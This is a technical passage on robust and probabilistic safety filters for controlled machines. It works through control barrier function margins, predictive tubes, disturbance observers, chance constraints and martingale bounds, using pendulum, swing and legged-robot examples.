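On the balancing pendulum, the game is easy to solve. If an unknown torque of up to 0.4 N·m can act in either direction, the opponent's best reply to full motor torque is always to oppose it, which leaves the controller with 2.6 of its 3 N·m. The largest robust safe set is therefore the largest safe set of a frictionless pendulum with a 2.6 N·m motor. At rest, it extends to 0.130 rad, compared with 0.151 rad without the disturbance.

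Larger machines need numerical solutions, and the grid computation grows exponentially, as it did without a disturbance. Fixing the control law in advance takes less computation. In *Safety on the Fly*, Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025) choose one control law, simulate it under different disturbances while the machine runs, and use the worst constraint violation as a barrier function. If the horizon is long enough to include the worst moment, the function is a valid CBF, though possibly conservative, because a better control law might keep the machine safe from states where the chosen one fails. On a real quadcopter, they treated the model error as a bounded disturbance, and the robust filter outperformed its nominal version.

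### Margins in a control barrier function

A *robust CBF* needs no game. It subtracts a margin $\sigma$ from the nominal rate in the usual inequality:

$$\nabla h(x)\bigl(f(x)+g(x)u\bigr)-\sigma(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)).$$

If $\sigma$ is at least the largest amount by which the error can lower $\dot h$, the true $\dot h$ satisfies the original inequality. Alan and colleagues credit the idea to Jankovic's 2018 work and put the many later versions into one framework.

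How large $\sigma$ must be depends on where the error enters. A *matched* error acts through the same channel as the command, as friction in the pendulum's pivot does, so the motor can cancel it if it is strong enough. An *unmatched* error, such as the tracked robot's sideways slip, acts elsewhere, and no command cancels it directly. Either kind may also grow with the command, for example when a motor delivers 20 percent less torque than requested. Suppose the matched part is at most $m_0+m_1\|u\|$ and the unmatched part at most $n_0+n_1\|u\|$. A sufficient margin is

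$$\sigma(x,u)=\|\nabla h(x)g(x)\|\,(m_0+m_1\|u\|)+\|\nabla h(x)\|\,(n_0+n_1\|u\|).$$

The factor $\nabla h\,g$ measures how strongly a command affects $h$, and a matched error affects $h$ equally strongly. Where this factor is zero, neither changes $h$, and the first part of the margin is also zero.

The terms with $\|u\|$ have two consequences. The filter's optimization is no longer a quadratic program but a second-order cone program, which is somewhat harder and still fast. More importantly, a larger command may now bring more error than benefit. Alan and colleagues prove that a solution exists if

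$$m_1<1-\frac{n_1}{\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is a lower bound on the strength with which the command acts on the state, and if the nominal motion alone satisfies the tightened inequality wherever the command has no effect on $h$. With a purely matched error, the first condition is simply $m_1<1$. An error as large as the command itself could cancel it entirely. The proof assumes unlimited commands, so a designer with a real motor still has to check that it can deliver what the inequality requires.

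### Repairing the pendulum

At the state where the nominal filter failed, 0.4 N·m of friction lowered $\dot h$ by about 0.46 per second, so the filter needs a margin of that size there. This margin moves the filter's limit from −2.21 to −2.61 N·m, exactly enough to cancel the friction. If there is no friction, the extra torque makes $h$ rise at 0.46 per second, and the filter has intervened more than it needed to.

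The repair fails elsewhere on the same ellipse. At $\theta=0.137$ rad and almost zero speed, balancing gravity takes 2.73 N·m. The margin raises this to 3.13 N·m, more than the motor can deliver, so the ellipse is no longer a valid safe set.

A smaller ellipse of the same shape works. With $a=0.128$ and $b=0.256$, the most demanding state needs 2.995 N·m, just within the limit. The safe set covers about 16.5 percent of the permitted rectangle instead of 19 percent. The reduction is modest partly because the friction is small compared with the motor's torque.

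The margin is also partly unnecessary. The set $D$ allows a torque of either sign at any time, whereas friction always opposes the motion. Friction lowers $\dot h$ only on a slow return to upright, in states that make up exactly a sixth of the ellipse. In the other five sixths, no margin against friction is needed.

The difference can determine whether the filter has an output. At $\theta=0.13$ rad, with the pendulum moving outward at 0.026 rad/s, the nominal filter on the original ellipse needs −2.8 N·m. The two-sided margin would raise the required magnitude to 3.2 N·m, beyond the motor's limit. But friction slows the pendulum as it moves outward, so the worst case is zero friction, and −2.8 N·m is enough even then.

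How far the pendulum can lean at rest and still be safe shows the same effect:

| Assumption about the pivot | Largest safe angle at rest |
|---|---|
| No friction | 0.151 rad |
| Torque of up to 0.4 N·m in either direction | 0.130 rad |
| Friction of 0 to 0.4 N·m, always opposing motion | 0.151 rad |
| Friction of exactly 0.4 N·m, always opposing motion | 0.171 rad |

In the last case, static friction helps the motor hold the pendulum up. Beyond 0.130 rad the motor can't bring the pendulum back from rest, but the pendulum is still safe while it stays stuck.

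A CBF doesn't automatically achieve this gain. If the designer keeps the safe set elliptical and accounts for friction opposing motion, $a$ can grow only from 0.128 to 0.130. The inequality must also hold just after the pendulum turns back, when friction acts outward, even though the pendulum would at worst stick there. Using the full 0.151 rad requires a safe set of a different shape, which the game can provide.

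### Repairing the swing

The child's swing needs much larger margins. Its changing length produces an entirely matched error, part of which grows with the torque because a shorter swing is easier to turn. Alan and colleagues allowed for length changes of up to 20 percent at up to 6 rad/s and obtained $m_0=310$ N·m and $m_1=0.4$. For comparison, gravity's restoring torque at the 30-degree limit is about 257 N·m.

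With these margins, the filter kept the swing inside its safe set in every simulation, over a range of frequencies and length changes. The bounds are approximate because they come from a first-order expansion in the change of length. At the shortest length, the exact effect of the torque is 56 percent above nominal, while the bound allows for only 40 percent. The motor is therefore stronger than the bound assumes, which does no harm here because the filter is the only source of torque.

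Alan and colleagues measured conservatism against an *oracle*, a filter with the exact model. They recorded 1,000 simulated runs of the oracle and calculated what torque the robust filter would have applied in the same states. The average difference levelled off at about 10 N·m, however they tuned $\alpha$. To make the swing move almost as it did under the oracle, they had to use $\alpha(h)=12h$ instead of $1.5h$, and the robust filter applied considerably larger torques along nearly the same path.

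### Tubes around predicted plans

A predictive filter cannot put its whole allowance into one inequality, because errors accumulate along the plan. *A Robust, Efficient Predictive Safety Filter* (2023) limits the accumulation with a constant $L$, the largest factor by which one step of the model can stretch the distance between two states. If each step adds an error of at most $\bar w$, then after $i$ steps the machine is within

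$$r_i=\bar w\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{i-1})$$

of its predicted state. The balls of radius $r_i$ around the plan form a *tube*, and the filter accepts a plan only if the whole tube meets the constraints. In effect, the $i$-th predicted state must keep a distance $r_i$ from the edge of the constraint set.

This restores the induction argument that failed for the nominal filter. After one step, the machine is at most $\bar w$ from its planned state. If it follows the rest of the old plan, it is at most $L^i\bar w$ from the old prediction after $i$ further steps. The old plan kept a distance of $r_{i+1}$ at that step, and $r_{i+1}-L^i\bar w=r_i$, the distance the new plan needs. At the end of the horizon, the designer must ensure that some command can return the state to the terminal set from anywhere within $L^{N-1}\bar w$ of it.

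The weakness is the growth of $r_i$ when $L$ exceeds one. *A Robust, Efficient Predictive Safety Filter* notes that a longer horizon gives the plan more freedom but also enlarges the margins, which may eventually leave no room for a plan. If a constant 0.4 N·m acts on the linearized pendulum and the plan makes no correction, the pendulum is 0.22 rad and 0.75 rad/s away from its prediction after one second, the horizon of the predictive filter that did best on the nominal model. The speed error is larger than the speed limit of 0.6 rad/s, so the tightened constraint excludes every state and the filter never finds a plan.

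Designers therefore usually let a feedback law correct deviations from the plan as they arise. For the linearized pendulum, a suitable law applies a torque of $-40$ N·m per radian of angular deviation and $-12.6$ N·m per rad/s of deviation in speed. With this law, no disturbance within ±0.4 N·m can push the pendulum more than 0.02 rad or 0.047 rad/s off its plan. The correction may need up to 0.8 N·m, which leaves 2.2 N·m for the plan. The plan can then hold the pendulum at rest at no more than about 0.11 rad, compared with 0.13 rad in the game.

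Filters with a fixed escape manoeuvre need similar allowances, since they simulate the manoeuvre with an imperfect model. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the error consists of known functions of the state and command, multiplied by unknown constant coefficients that each lie within a known interval. The filter simulates the manoeuvre with estimated coefficients and tightens the constraints by a bound on the resulting prediction error. This error model can preserve the direction of friction, since viscous friction with an unknown positive coefficient always opposes motion. But the method requires smooth dynamics, which rules out the jump in dry friction when the motion reverses.

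### Disturbance observers

A fixed margin guards against the worst disturbance in $D$ even when the actual disturbance is small and steady. A *disturbance observer* estimates it while the machine runs, by comparing the measured motion with the model's prediction. van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Disturbance Observers for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, use one of the simplest kinds. With a single gain $\lambda$, it is

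$$\hat d=\lambda(x-\xi),\qquad \dot\xi=f(x)+g(x)u+\hat d .$$

Differentiating the first equation gives $\dot{\hat d}=\lambda(d-\hat d)$, so the estimate moves towards the true disturbance at a speed proportional to the gap. If the disturbance never exceeds $\delta_d$ in size and never changes faster than $\delta_v$, the estimation error satisfies

$$\|d-\hat d\|\ \le\ \delta_d\,e^{-\lambda t}+\frac{\delta_v}{\lambda}\bigl(1-e^{-\lambda t}\bigr).$$

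The influence of $\delta_d$ fades, and eventually the filter needs a margin only for an error of $\delta_v/\lambda$. The observer has replaced a bound on the disturbance's size with a bound on its rate of change. Predictive methods must also account for future disturbances, which nobody can measure. Van Wijk and colleagues hold the current estimate constant over the simulated escape and enlarge the margins to cover how far the real disturbance could drift during that time.

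On the swing, Alan and colleagues used an observer that estimates the error's effect on $\dot h$ directly. They put the effect's maximum rate of change at about 8 per second squared. With a gain of 40 per second, the remaining margin is 0.2 per second. When the swing passes through the vertical at the edge of the safe set, the fixed margin is at least 4.8 per second, more than 20 times as large. Where the swing comes to rest at the edge, the fixed margin is only about 0.44 per second, and at the point of greatest angle it is zero, while the observer's margin is still 0.2.

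Overall, the observer brought the filter's torques closer to the oracle's, and the gap narrowed as the gain rose. Reducing the margin inside the safe set, while keeping its full value at the boundary where the proof requires it, narrowed the gap further. However, high gains make the system more sensitive to imperfections such as motor delays. By the paper's figures, the proof also requires a gain above 32 per second, so the theorem doesn't cover the reported simulations with gains of 20 to 30, although these remained safe.

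In *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems*, Fikri (2026) compared the two approaches when torque is scarce. A simulated two-wheeled balancing robot with a wheel torque of at most 1.18 N·m had to stay within 8 cm of its starting point and 0.25 rad of upright while an outside force of up to 12 N pushed it. Fikri tested 16 combinations of errors in the model's coefficients.

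The filter with a fixed bound had no valid command even at time zero, when the robot stood upright and still. With Fikri's parameters, guarding against a 12 N push in one direction required at least 0.76 N·m of torque one way, and guarding against the same push in the other direction required at least 0.76 N·m the other way. No command can satisfy both requirements, however strong the motor. The contradiction depends on the settings of the barrier functions, which Fikri kept the same for every method. Doubling both gains from 8 to 16 would have removed it at time zero, though perhaps not later.

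Fikri's observer-based filter completed all 16 cases, but at the tightest moment the permitted torques ranged only from 1.1727 to 1.18 N·m. When the simulations included nonlinear effects outside the assumed bounds, the unchanged filter completed 8 of 16.

These observers handle dry friction poorly. When the pendulum stops swinging outward and turns back, the friction torque jumps from 0.4 N·m inward to 0.4 N·m outward, so no finite $\delta_v$ exists. Just after the jump, the estimate still points inward, so the filter applies up to 0.8 N·m too little inward torque, often when the pendulum is near the edge of its safe set. With a gain of 20 per second, the estimate takes about 0.12 seconds to correct 90 percent of the error.

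Smoothing the friction model makes the disturbance's rate of change finite but not small. Suppose the friction is proportional to $\tanh(\dot\theta/0.01)$, with $\dot\theta$ in rad/s, and the pendulum accelerates at 1 rad/s² as it passes through zero speed. The disturbance then changes at up to 20 rad/s³, and a gain of 20 per second gives a margin of 1 rad/s². This is five times the effect of the friction itself, so a fixed margin of 0.2 rad/s² would be valid and smaller.

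### Accepting a limited exit

Both approaches so far require some bound in advance. *Input-to-state safety* is weaker and works without one. It lets a disturbance push the state out of the safe set, as long as the violation remains in proportion to the disturbance. Formally,

$$h(x(t))\ \ge\ \beta\bigl(h(x_0),t\bigr)-\rho\Bigl(\sup_{0\le s\le t}\|d(s)\|\Bigr).$$

The function $\beta$ describes how the influence of the starting point fades, and $\rho$ is an increasing function that is zero when there is no disturbance. Krstic (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters*, traces the property to his 2006 work on control without overshoot. He prefers the name disturbance-to-state safety because "input" normally suggests the command in control theory.

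For a matched disturbance, a filter can obtain this property with the margin $\sigma=k\|\nabla h\,g\|^2$, where $k$ is a positive number of the designer's choice. Write $s$ for $\|\nabla h\,g\|$ and let $\alpha(h)=\gamma h$. If the largest disturbance that actually occurs is $\bar d$, then

$$\dot h\ \ge\ -\gamma h+ks^2-s\bar d\ \ge\ -\gamma h-\frac{\bar d^{\,2}}{4k},$$

where the second step holds because $ks^2-s\bar d$ is smallest at $s=\bar d/(2k)$. If the state starts in the safe set, $h$ therefore never falls below $-\bar d^{\,2}/(4\gamma k)$. The filter doesn't use $\bar d$, and a larger $k$ makes the excursion as small as the designer likes. Someone who later learns $\bar d$ can calculate the excursion and check that it stays within the constraints.

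Input-to-state safety removes the need to know the disturbance bound, but the motor's torque is again the limitation. At $\theta=0.137$ rad and zero speed, the motor has 0.27 N·m left after balancing gravity, which permits $k\approx0.15$. With 0.4 N·m of friction and $\gamma=0.2$, $h$ is then guaranteed only to stay above about −1.35. For a pendulum at rest, this corresponds to 0.21 rad, far beyond the angle at which the motor can hold it. The inequality stops having a solution before the pendulum gets there, so the guarantee is empty.

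### Learning the worst case by playing against it

The game gives the largest safe set but is too expensive for a machine with many state variables, and the margins are cheap but need a hand-made barrier function. Oh and colleagues combine the two with *adversarial reinforcement learning*, in which neural networks learn both sides of the game by trial and error. They first prove that the exact value function $V$ is itself a robust CBF for discrete-time models. They then define

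$$Q(x,u,d)=\min\bigl\{\ell(x),\,V(F(x,u,d))\bigr\},$$

the value of the game after a given command and disturbance. The filter chooses the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies

$$\min_{d\in D}Q(x,u,d)\ \ge\ \beta(V(x)),$$

where $\beta$ is an increasing function with $\beta(0)=0$ and $\beta(r)\le r$. It sets how much of the current safety value the filter must preserve over one step. Once the networks have learned $Q$, the filter needs no equations of motion, so a simulator is enough for the whole design.

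Training involves three networks. One estimates $Q$, a second chooses commands to raise it, and a third takes each command as input and chooses a disturbance to lower it. The disturbance network learns at a faster rate so that it keeps up with the controller. Oh and colleagues then train it further against many different controllers, because the filter may choose commands that did not come up in its original training. While the machine runs, this network supplies the disturbance in the inequality, so the filter does not need a separate search for the worst case.

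The test system was a pendulum with the same equations as before, a 20 N·m torque limit and a horizontal force of up to 2 N. The learned safe set nearly matched the exact set computed on a grid and was much larger than the sets of two hand-designed barrier functions. In twenty runs from near the edge of each filter's set, against a computed worst-case disturbance, no filter failed.

The harder test was a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with a 36-dimensional state. The opponent could push its body with up to 50 N at any point and in any direction, and a run failed if a corner of the body came within 10 cm of the ground. Over 50 runs, the robot stayed safe in 16 percent without a filter and in 38 percent with a filter that switched to a learned emergency controller at the last moment. With the new filter, it stayed safe in every run and also walked forward steadily, which the switching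 filter often prevented. Oh and colleagues attribute the switching filter's poor result to errors in its networks, because intervening so late leaves no time to correct for them.

The result is impressive for a machine of this size, but it is no longer a worst-case guarantee, because the theorem holds for the exact $V$ and $Q$ and the networks only approximate them. For the trained filter, Oh and colleagues prove robustness only against disturbance strategies close to the learned one, and only if the learned strategy is locally the worst. A very different strategy might still bring the robot down. Even against the learned strategy, 50 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6 percent.

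## Probability distributions and chance constraints

A probabilistic model keeps the equation of motion $x_{k+1}=F(x_k,u_k,d_k)$ but treats each $d_k$ as a random draw from a probability distribution. Designers usually assume that the draws at different steps are independent and come from the same distribution.

With such a model, the filter no longer has to prevent every failure. A *chance constraint* requires only that safety hold with at least a stated probability. Hsu and colleagues write its strictest form as

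$$\Pr\bigl(x_k\in X\ \text{for all } k\ge 0\bigr)\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon .$$

If $\varepsilon=0$ and the distribution covers the whole set $D$, the chance constraint is the same as the robust condition. For any larger $\varepsilon$, the machine may fail even when every assumption in the model is correct.

### Safety per step, per run and for all time

Many filters enforce something weaker than this formula, such as a probability of safety at each single step or over a run of $H$ steps. The period makes an enormous difference. Suppose a machine is safe with probability 99.9 percent at each step and the steps are independent. One minute at 50 Hz is 3,000 steps, and the probability of getting through all of them is

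$$0.999^{3000}\approx 0.05 .$$

About 95 percent of one-minute runs would therefore include a failure. For 99.9 percent safety over the whole minute, the risk per step has to be about one in three million.

Without independence, the per-step probability gives very little information about the whole run. If one machine in a thousand has a defective bearing and fails at every step, and the others never fail, each step is safe with probability 99.9 percent, and so is the whole run. If instead every run fails at exactly one of its thousand steps, with each step equally likely, each step is still safe with probability 99.9 percent, but every run fails.

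*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* removes this ambiguity by requiring that, from every state in the safe set, the machine stays in the set at the next step with probability at least $1-\delta$. Because the disturbances are independent, the machine's past affects the risk only through its current state. The probability of staying in the set for $H$ steps is a product of $H$ factors, each at least $1-\delta$, so it is at least $(1-\delta)^H$.

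### Unbounded noise

The normal distribution, the usual model of random noise, has no largest value. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) illustrates the consequence with a machine whose next state is $x_{k+1}=u_k+d_k$, where $d_k$ is normal with standard deviation 1. The machine is safe while $|x|<1$. The best command is always zero, but even then each step has a 32 percent chance of failure, and about 2 percent of runs last ten steps.

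More generally, if the state has a probability of at least $p>0$ of leaving the constraint set at every step, whatever the current state and command, then the probability of staying inside for $N$ steps is at most $(1-p)^N$, which tends to zero as $N$ grows. Such a $p$ always exists when the constraint set is bounded and normal noise with fixed variance is added to the state at every step. A stronger motor cannot prevent the eventual exit, because the noise is added after the command is chosen.

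Eventual failure may still be too far off to matter. If the standard deviation in the example were one sixth instead of 1, the risk per step would be about two in a billion, and at 50 Hz the average time to failure would be almost four months. A useful guarantee for such a model therefore has to apply to a stated period of time.

### The martingale bound

Multiplying per-step probabilities is one way to bound the risk of a whole run. Another is to track the average of a single function $B$ of the state, with three properties:

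$$B(x)\ge 0 \text{ everywhere},\qquad B(x)\ge 1 \text{ in every unsafe state},\qquad \mathbb E\bigl[B(x_{k+1})\mid x_k\bigr]\le B(x_k)+c \text{ in every safe state.}$$

The third property allows $B$ to rise by at most $c$ per step on average. The failure probability then satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{failure within } T \text{ steps})\ \le\ B(x_0)+cT .$$

Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, trace this type of bound to Kushner's work on the stability of random systems. The proof is short. Freeze the state at the moment of the first failure, if there is one, and define

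$$W_k=B(x_k)+c\,(T-k).$$

The last term falls by $c$ at every step, which cancels the permitted rise in $B$. The expected value of $W$ therefore never increases, which makes $W$ a *supermartingale*. $W$ starts at $B(x_0)+cT$, so its expected value at time $T$ is at most $B(x_0)+cT$. At time $T$, $W$ equals $B(x_T)$, which is at least 1 in every run that failed and at least 0 in every other run, so its expected value is at least the probability of failure.

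In a numerical example, a robot walks along a corridor with walls 0.5 m on either side of the centre line, and $y$ is its signed distance from that line. Each step adds a normally distributed sideways error with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The filter accepts only commands that would bring the robot to within $0.9\,|y|$ of the line without this error.

The function $B=(y/0.5)^2$ has the required properties. Its expected value rises by at most $c=0.0004$ per step, with the largest rise at the centre line. For a robot that starts there, the bound is 4 percent over 100 steps. Over one minute (3,000 steps), it is 120 percent, which is useless.

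The function $B=(y/0.5)^4$ also works, and it rises by at most $3.2\times10^{-6}$ per step. It gives a bound of just under 1 percent for the whole minute, with the same robot and filter. Even this bound is far too pessimistic, because the standard deviation of the robot's position never exceeds 2.3 cm, which puts the walls about 22 standard deviations away.

The bound thus depends heavily on the choice of $B$. Santoyo and colleagues use a computer to search for $B$ among polynomials, and report that higher degrees tend to give tighter bounds but take longer to compute. They also use a more flexible condition that accounts for how strongly the machine returns towards safety. For the quadratic function in the corridor, this condition lowers the one-minute bound from 120 to 70 percent.

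### Filters that constrain an average

Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, turned this kind of bound into a safety filter. Their function $h$ is non-negative in the safe set, as before, and never exceeds a maximum $M$. The filter picks the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies

$$\mathbb E\bigl[h(x_{k+1})\mid x_k\bigr]\ \ge\ \alpha\,h(x_k),\qquad 0<\alpha<1 ,$$

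and the probability of leaving the safe set within $K$ steps is then at most

$$1-\frac{h(x_0)}{M}\,\alpha^K .$$

The expected value of $h$ is often hard to compute, so many filters evaluate $h$ at the expected next state instead. For a dome-shaped $h$ this overestimates the expected value, because random errors lower $h$ on average. In the corridor, with $h=0.25-y^2$, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ lowers the expected value by exactly $\sigma^2$. Cosner and colleagues subtract an allowance for this effect, based on the curvature of $h$ and the variance of the noise.

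They tested the filter on a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that had to walk 7 m along a path 1 m wide. Over 50 runs per controller, their filter led to fewer and smaller violations than a filter that ignored the noise, and than no filter. The theoretical bound on the probability of failure was of little use here, because it reaches 63 percent after 100 steps with their setting of $\alpha=0.99$ and a start on the centre line. In another simulation, where the controller drove a point mass hard towards a wall, the bound was again far above the failure rate in 500 runs.

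One reason for the gap is that the bound uses only the average of $h$ and ignores its spread. In their 2024 paper, Cosner and colleagues replace it with a bound based on Freedman's inequality, which uses two more numbers. One is the most that $h$ can fall short of its expected value in a single step, here called $b$, and the other is the variance $\sigma^2$ of $h$ over one step. If $h$ does not fall on average, the failure probability over $K$ steps is at most

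$$\left(\frac{v}{\lambda+v}\right)^{\lambda+v}e^{\lambda},\qquad \lambda=\frac{h(x_0)}{b},\quad v=\frac{K\sigma^2}{b^2}.$$

Suppose $h$ starts at 5, never exceeds 10 and can fall at most 1 below its expected value in any step. Over 100 steps, the older bound is 50 percent whatever the variance. The new bound is 31 percent if the standard deviation per step is 0.3, and 0.3 percent if it is 0.1.

The new bound also works when $h$ has no maximum, as with the distance to an obstacle. Cosner and colleagues used it for a simplified model of a two-legged robot walking around an obstacle. It requires a finite $b$, which rules out normal noise. The bound therefore partly returns to the bounded sets of the previous section, but it also uses the variance.

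### Filters that constrain a probability

*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* puts the chance constraint directly into the filter:

$$\Pr\bigl(h(x_{k+1})\ge\alpha h(x_k)\bigr)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

Checking the chance constraint exactly requires the full distribution, so the paper derives four conditions that need less information. One of them uses only the mean and variance of $h(x_{k+1})-\alpha h(x_k)$ and requires the mean to be at least $\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$ standard deviations above zero. That is 3 standard deviations for $\delta=0.1$, but about 1,700 for the one-in-three-million risk per step needed to keep the system safe for a minute.

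A designer who knows that the quantity is normally distributed needs only 5 standard deviations for the same risk. Most of the filter's permissiveness at low risks therefore comes from an assumption about very rare disturbances, which is also the hardest assumption to check.

The paper compared the four conditions and the average-based filter from 2023 on a simulated four-legged robot in a corridor 1 m wide. The table gives each filter's average computing time per step and the smallest noise level at which it had no valid command.

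| Condition | Information about the noise | Noise level with no valid command | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov | Mean, with an upper limit on $h$ | 0.03 m | 3.5 ms |
| Cantelli | Mean and variance | 0.16 m | 3.8 ms |
| Hoeffding | 3,252 samples, with limits on $h$ | 0.13 m | 3.9 ms |
| Scenario | 113 samples | 0.21 m | 80 ms |
| Average-based filter (2023) | Mean | 0.25 m | 3.5 ms |

With $\delta=0.1$ and runs of 20 steps, the theory guaranteed only that at least 12 percent of runs would be safe, and all four new filters did much better. The average-based filter tolerated the most noise but did not meet the required safety level.

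*Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2025) gets closer to the permitted risk by describing every obstacle with flat faces. Because each face is flat, only the part of the noise directed at it matters. The filter therefore needs a single number for each face, the distance that this part of the noise exceeds with no more than the permitted probability. This number exists for any noise distribution and does not depend on the command.

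In the corridor test, the noise had a standard deviation of 3 cm. If the robot is allowed to fail in 10 percent of 20-step runs, the permitted risk is 0.53 percent per step. The filter assigns half of this risk to each wall, so the predicted next position must be at least 8.4 cm from both. Under the same requirement, the average-based filter lets the robot plan to move only 2 cm sideways from the centre line.

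Over 5,000 runs with a controller that steered towards one wall, the new filter failed in 3.7 percent and the average-based filter in 0.02 percent. Both met the 10 percent limit, but the average-based filter restricted the robot far more than the limit required. Much of the gap between the new filter's failure rate and the limit was risk allotted to the other wall, which the robot was not approaching.

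When Teuwen and colleagues lowered the limit to 1 percent, their filter failed in 0.46 percent of runs, while the average-based filter had no valid command. Its condition allowed the expected value of $h$ to fall by only 0.00013 in the first step, but the noise alone lowers it by 0.0009.

In a larger simulation with 13 irregular obstacles and 150 steps, the new filter took 5.4 ms per step on average. A version for unknown distributions replaces the exact margins with estimates from samples.

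### A refuted almost-sure guarantee

Continuous-time models usually represent noise as Brownian motion, a path that moves at random over every interval, however short. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020), by Andrew Clark, appeared to show that a CBF filter could guarantee safety for all time with probability 1 under such noise. The condition was a direct copy of the ordinary CBF inequality, with the average rate of change of $h$ in place of its exact rate:

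$$\nabla h\,(f+gu)+\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\bigl(\sigma^{\mathsf T}\nabla^2h\,\sigma\bigr)\ \ge\ -h .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, and the second term accounts for the curvature of $h$. At least five later papers relied on the result.

*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the claim that these functions guarantee safety with probability 1, using a simple example. A particle on a line follows Brownian motion and is safe while $x\ge0$. With $h(x)=x$, the average rate of change of $h$ is zero, which is at least $-x$ everywhere in the safe set, so the barrier condition holds. But a particle that starts at $x=1$ becomes unsafe within one unit of time with probability 32 percent, and eventually with probability 1.

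The ordinary CBF inequality works because, without noise, the state moves exactly as its rate of change predicts. Over a short time $t$, that motion is proportional to $t$, but Brownian motion moves the state by roughly $\sqrt t$, which is much larger. The noise therefore dominates near the boundary, and a condition on the average motion cannot prevent a crossing.

The original proof split time at the moments when $h$ crossed a chosen level, alternately downwards and upwards, and proved the claim on each interval in turn by induction. This covers all future time only if the crossing times go to infinity. Brownian motion crosses a level infinitely often immediately after first reaching it, so all the crossing times in the example coincide and the induction doesn't prove the claim for any time after that instant.

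So and colleagues also derived a correct condition. If $s$ is the strength of the noise in $h$, the average rate of change must satisfy

$$\text{average rate of }h\ \ge\ \frac{s^2}{h}-h^2\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is again an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The required push away from the boundary grows without limit as $h$ approaches zero, unless the noise fades there. Even an unlimited push can be too weak. With noise of constant strength 1, a push of $1/\sqrt h$ still lets the state reach the boundary with positive probability, while a push of $1/h$ prevents it.

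In *Author's Reply to 'Comment(s) on "Control barrier functions for stochastic systems"'* (2025), Clark agreed that the theorem was wrong. He also gave a corrected proof for *reciprocal* barrier functions, which tend to infinity at the boundary and do guarantee safety with probability 1.

In *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, Nishimura and Hoshino (2022) study other conditions for almost-sure safety and a barrier function that only bounds the probability of staying safe. When a motor has limited torque and noise persists at the boundary of the safe set, the realistic aim is to bound that probability.

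### Friction as independent noise

Most of these filters assume that the noise at each step is independent, but a bearing that is stiff now will still be stiff 20 milliseconds later. Independent errors partly cancel, so over 100 steps, errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 have a sum with a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt{100}=1$. A constant error of 0.1 adds up to 10 over the same 100 steps. Under the independent model, that is ten standard deviations from the mean, which is practically impossible for normal errors.

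The balancing pendulum shows the same effect. Its 0.4 N·m of pivot friction changes the acceleration by 0.2 rad/s², so over one second of motion in one direction it changes the speed by 0.2 rad/s. Independent random torques with a standard deviation of 0.4 N·m, drawn 50 times a second, would typically change it by only 0.03 rad/s.

If the designer keeps the same standard deviation per step and runs the filter at 1,000 Hz, the typical change falls to 0.006 rad/s. The calculated risk drops, although the friction in the pivot has not changed.

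A distribution with a non-zero mean can account for a steady push if the push has the same direction and size in every run, which may partly explain the success of the published filters. In the A1 simulation, Cosner and colleagues treated the whole mismatch between the simple and full robot models as independent noise. From 15 minutes of walking data, they estimated an average sideways error of 3.4 mm per step and a random variation of at most 23 mm. If both accumulate uncorrected, the average error outweighs the random variation after about 50 steps. Their filter included the average error in its predictions and the ordinary filter did not, so the comparison does not show how much the treatment of randomness contributed.

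The same question arises for the Unitree GO2 robot on the slippery, sideways-tilted ramp, where both the nominal filter and the unfiltered controller failed. The filter from *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* succeeded in 4 of 5 runs, using a distribution measured over 5,000 steps on that course. Those measurements included the ramp's steady sideways push, so on a ramp that tilts the other way, the same distribution would make the filter compensate for a push from the wrong side. Five runs are also too few to establish a failure rate.

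### A random but persistent parameter

Probability theory does not require independent errors. A designer can instead treat the friction coefficient $\theta$ as a single random draw that stays fixed for the whole run:

$$x_{k+1}=F(x_k,u_k,\theta,d_k),\qquad \theta_{k+1}=\theta_k .$$

If $\theta$ is treated as part of the state, the remaining noise $d_k$ can be independent again, and the martingale bound holds for a function $B(x,\theta)$. This also gives the correct standard deviation for summed errors. If the constant error in the earlier example is random with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, its sum over 100 steps has a standard deviation of 10.

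The filter cannot measure $\theta$ directly, so it must work with a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible values of $\theta$ that it updates after every measurement. Computing with a whole distribution is much harder than computing with a known state. Zhao, Cai and Yin (2026), in *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints*, constrain the expected value of $h$ under such a belief. They replace the expected value with a simpler, conservative bound to make the computation fast enough.

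When a quantity is hidden, a filter can also fail because its estimate is wrong. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (2026) splits the risk into the probability that the estimated value of $h$ falls below a threshold and the probability that the estimate looks safe when the true value is negative. Raising the threshold lowers the second probability but raises the first, so the paper chooses the threshold that minimizes the bound on the total risk. Both papers study uncertain states in general rather than friction, but an unknown friction coefficient raises the same problems.

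Learning the coefficient also takes time, and during the first few steps the filter has to allow for almost the full range of possible values. Suppose each measurement in the example shows the constant error plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 25 steps, the uncertainty about the constant has fallen from 0.1 to about 0.02. Over the next 75 steps, it contributes an uncertainty of 1.5 to the sum instead of 7.5. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) similarly argues for learning a fixed parameter while the machine runs, because guarding permanently against its worst value requires more conservative commands.

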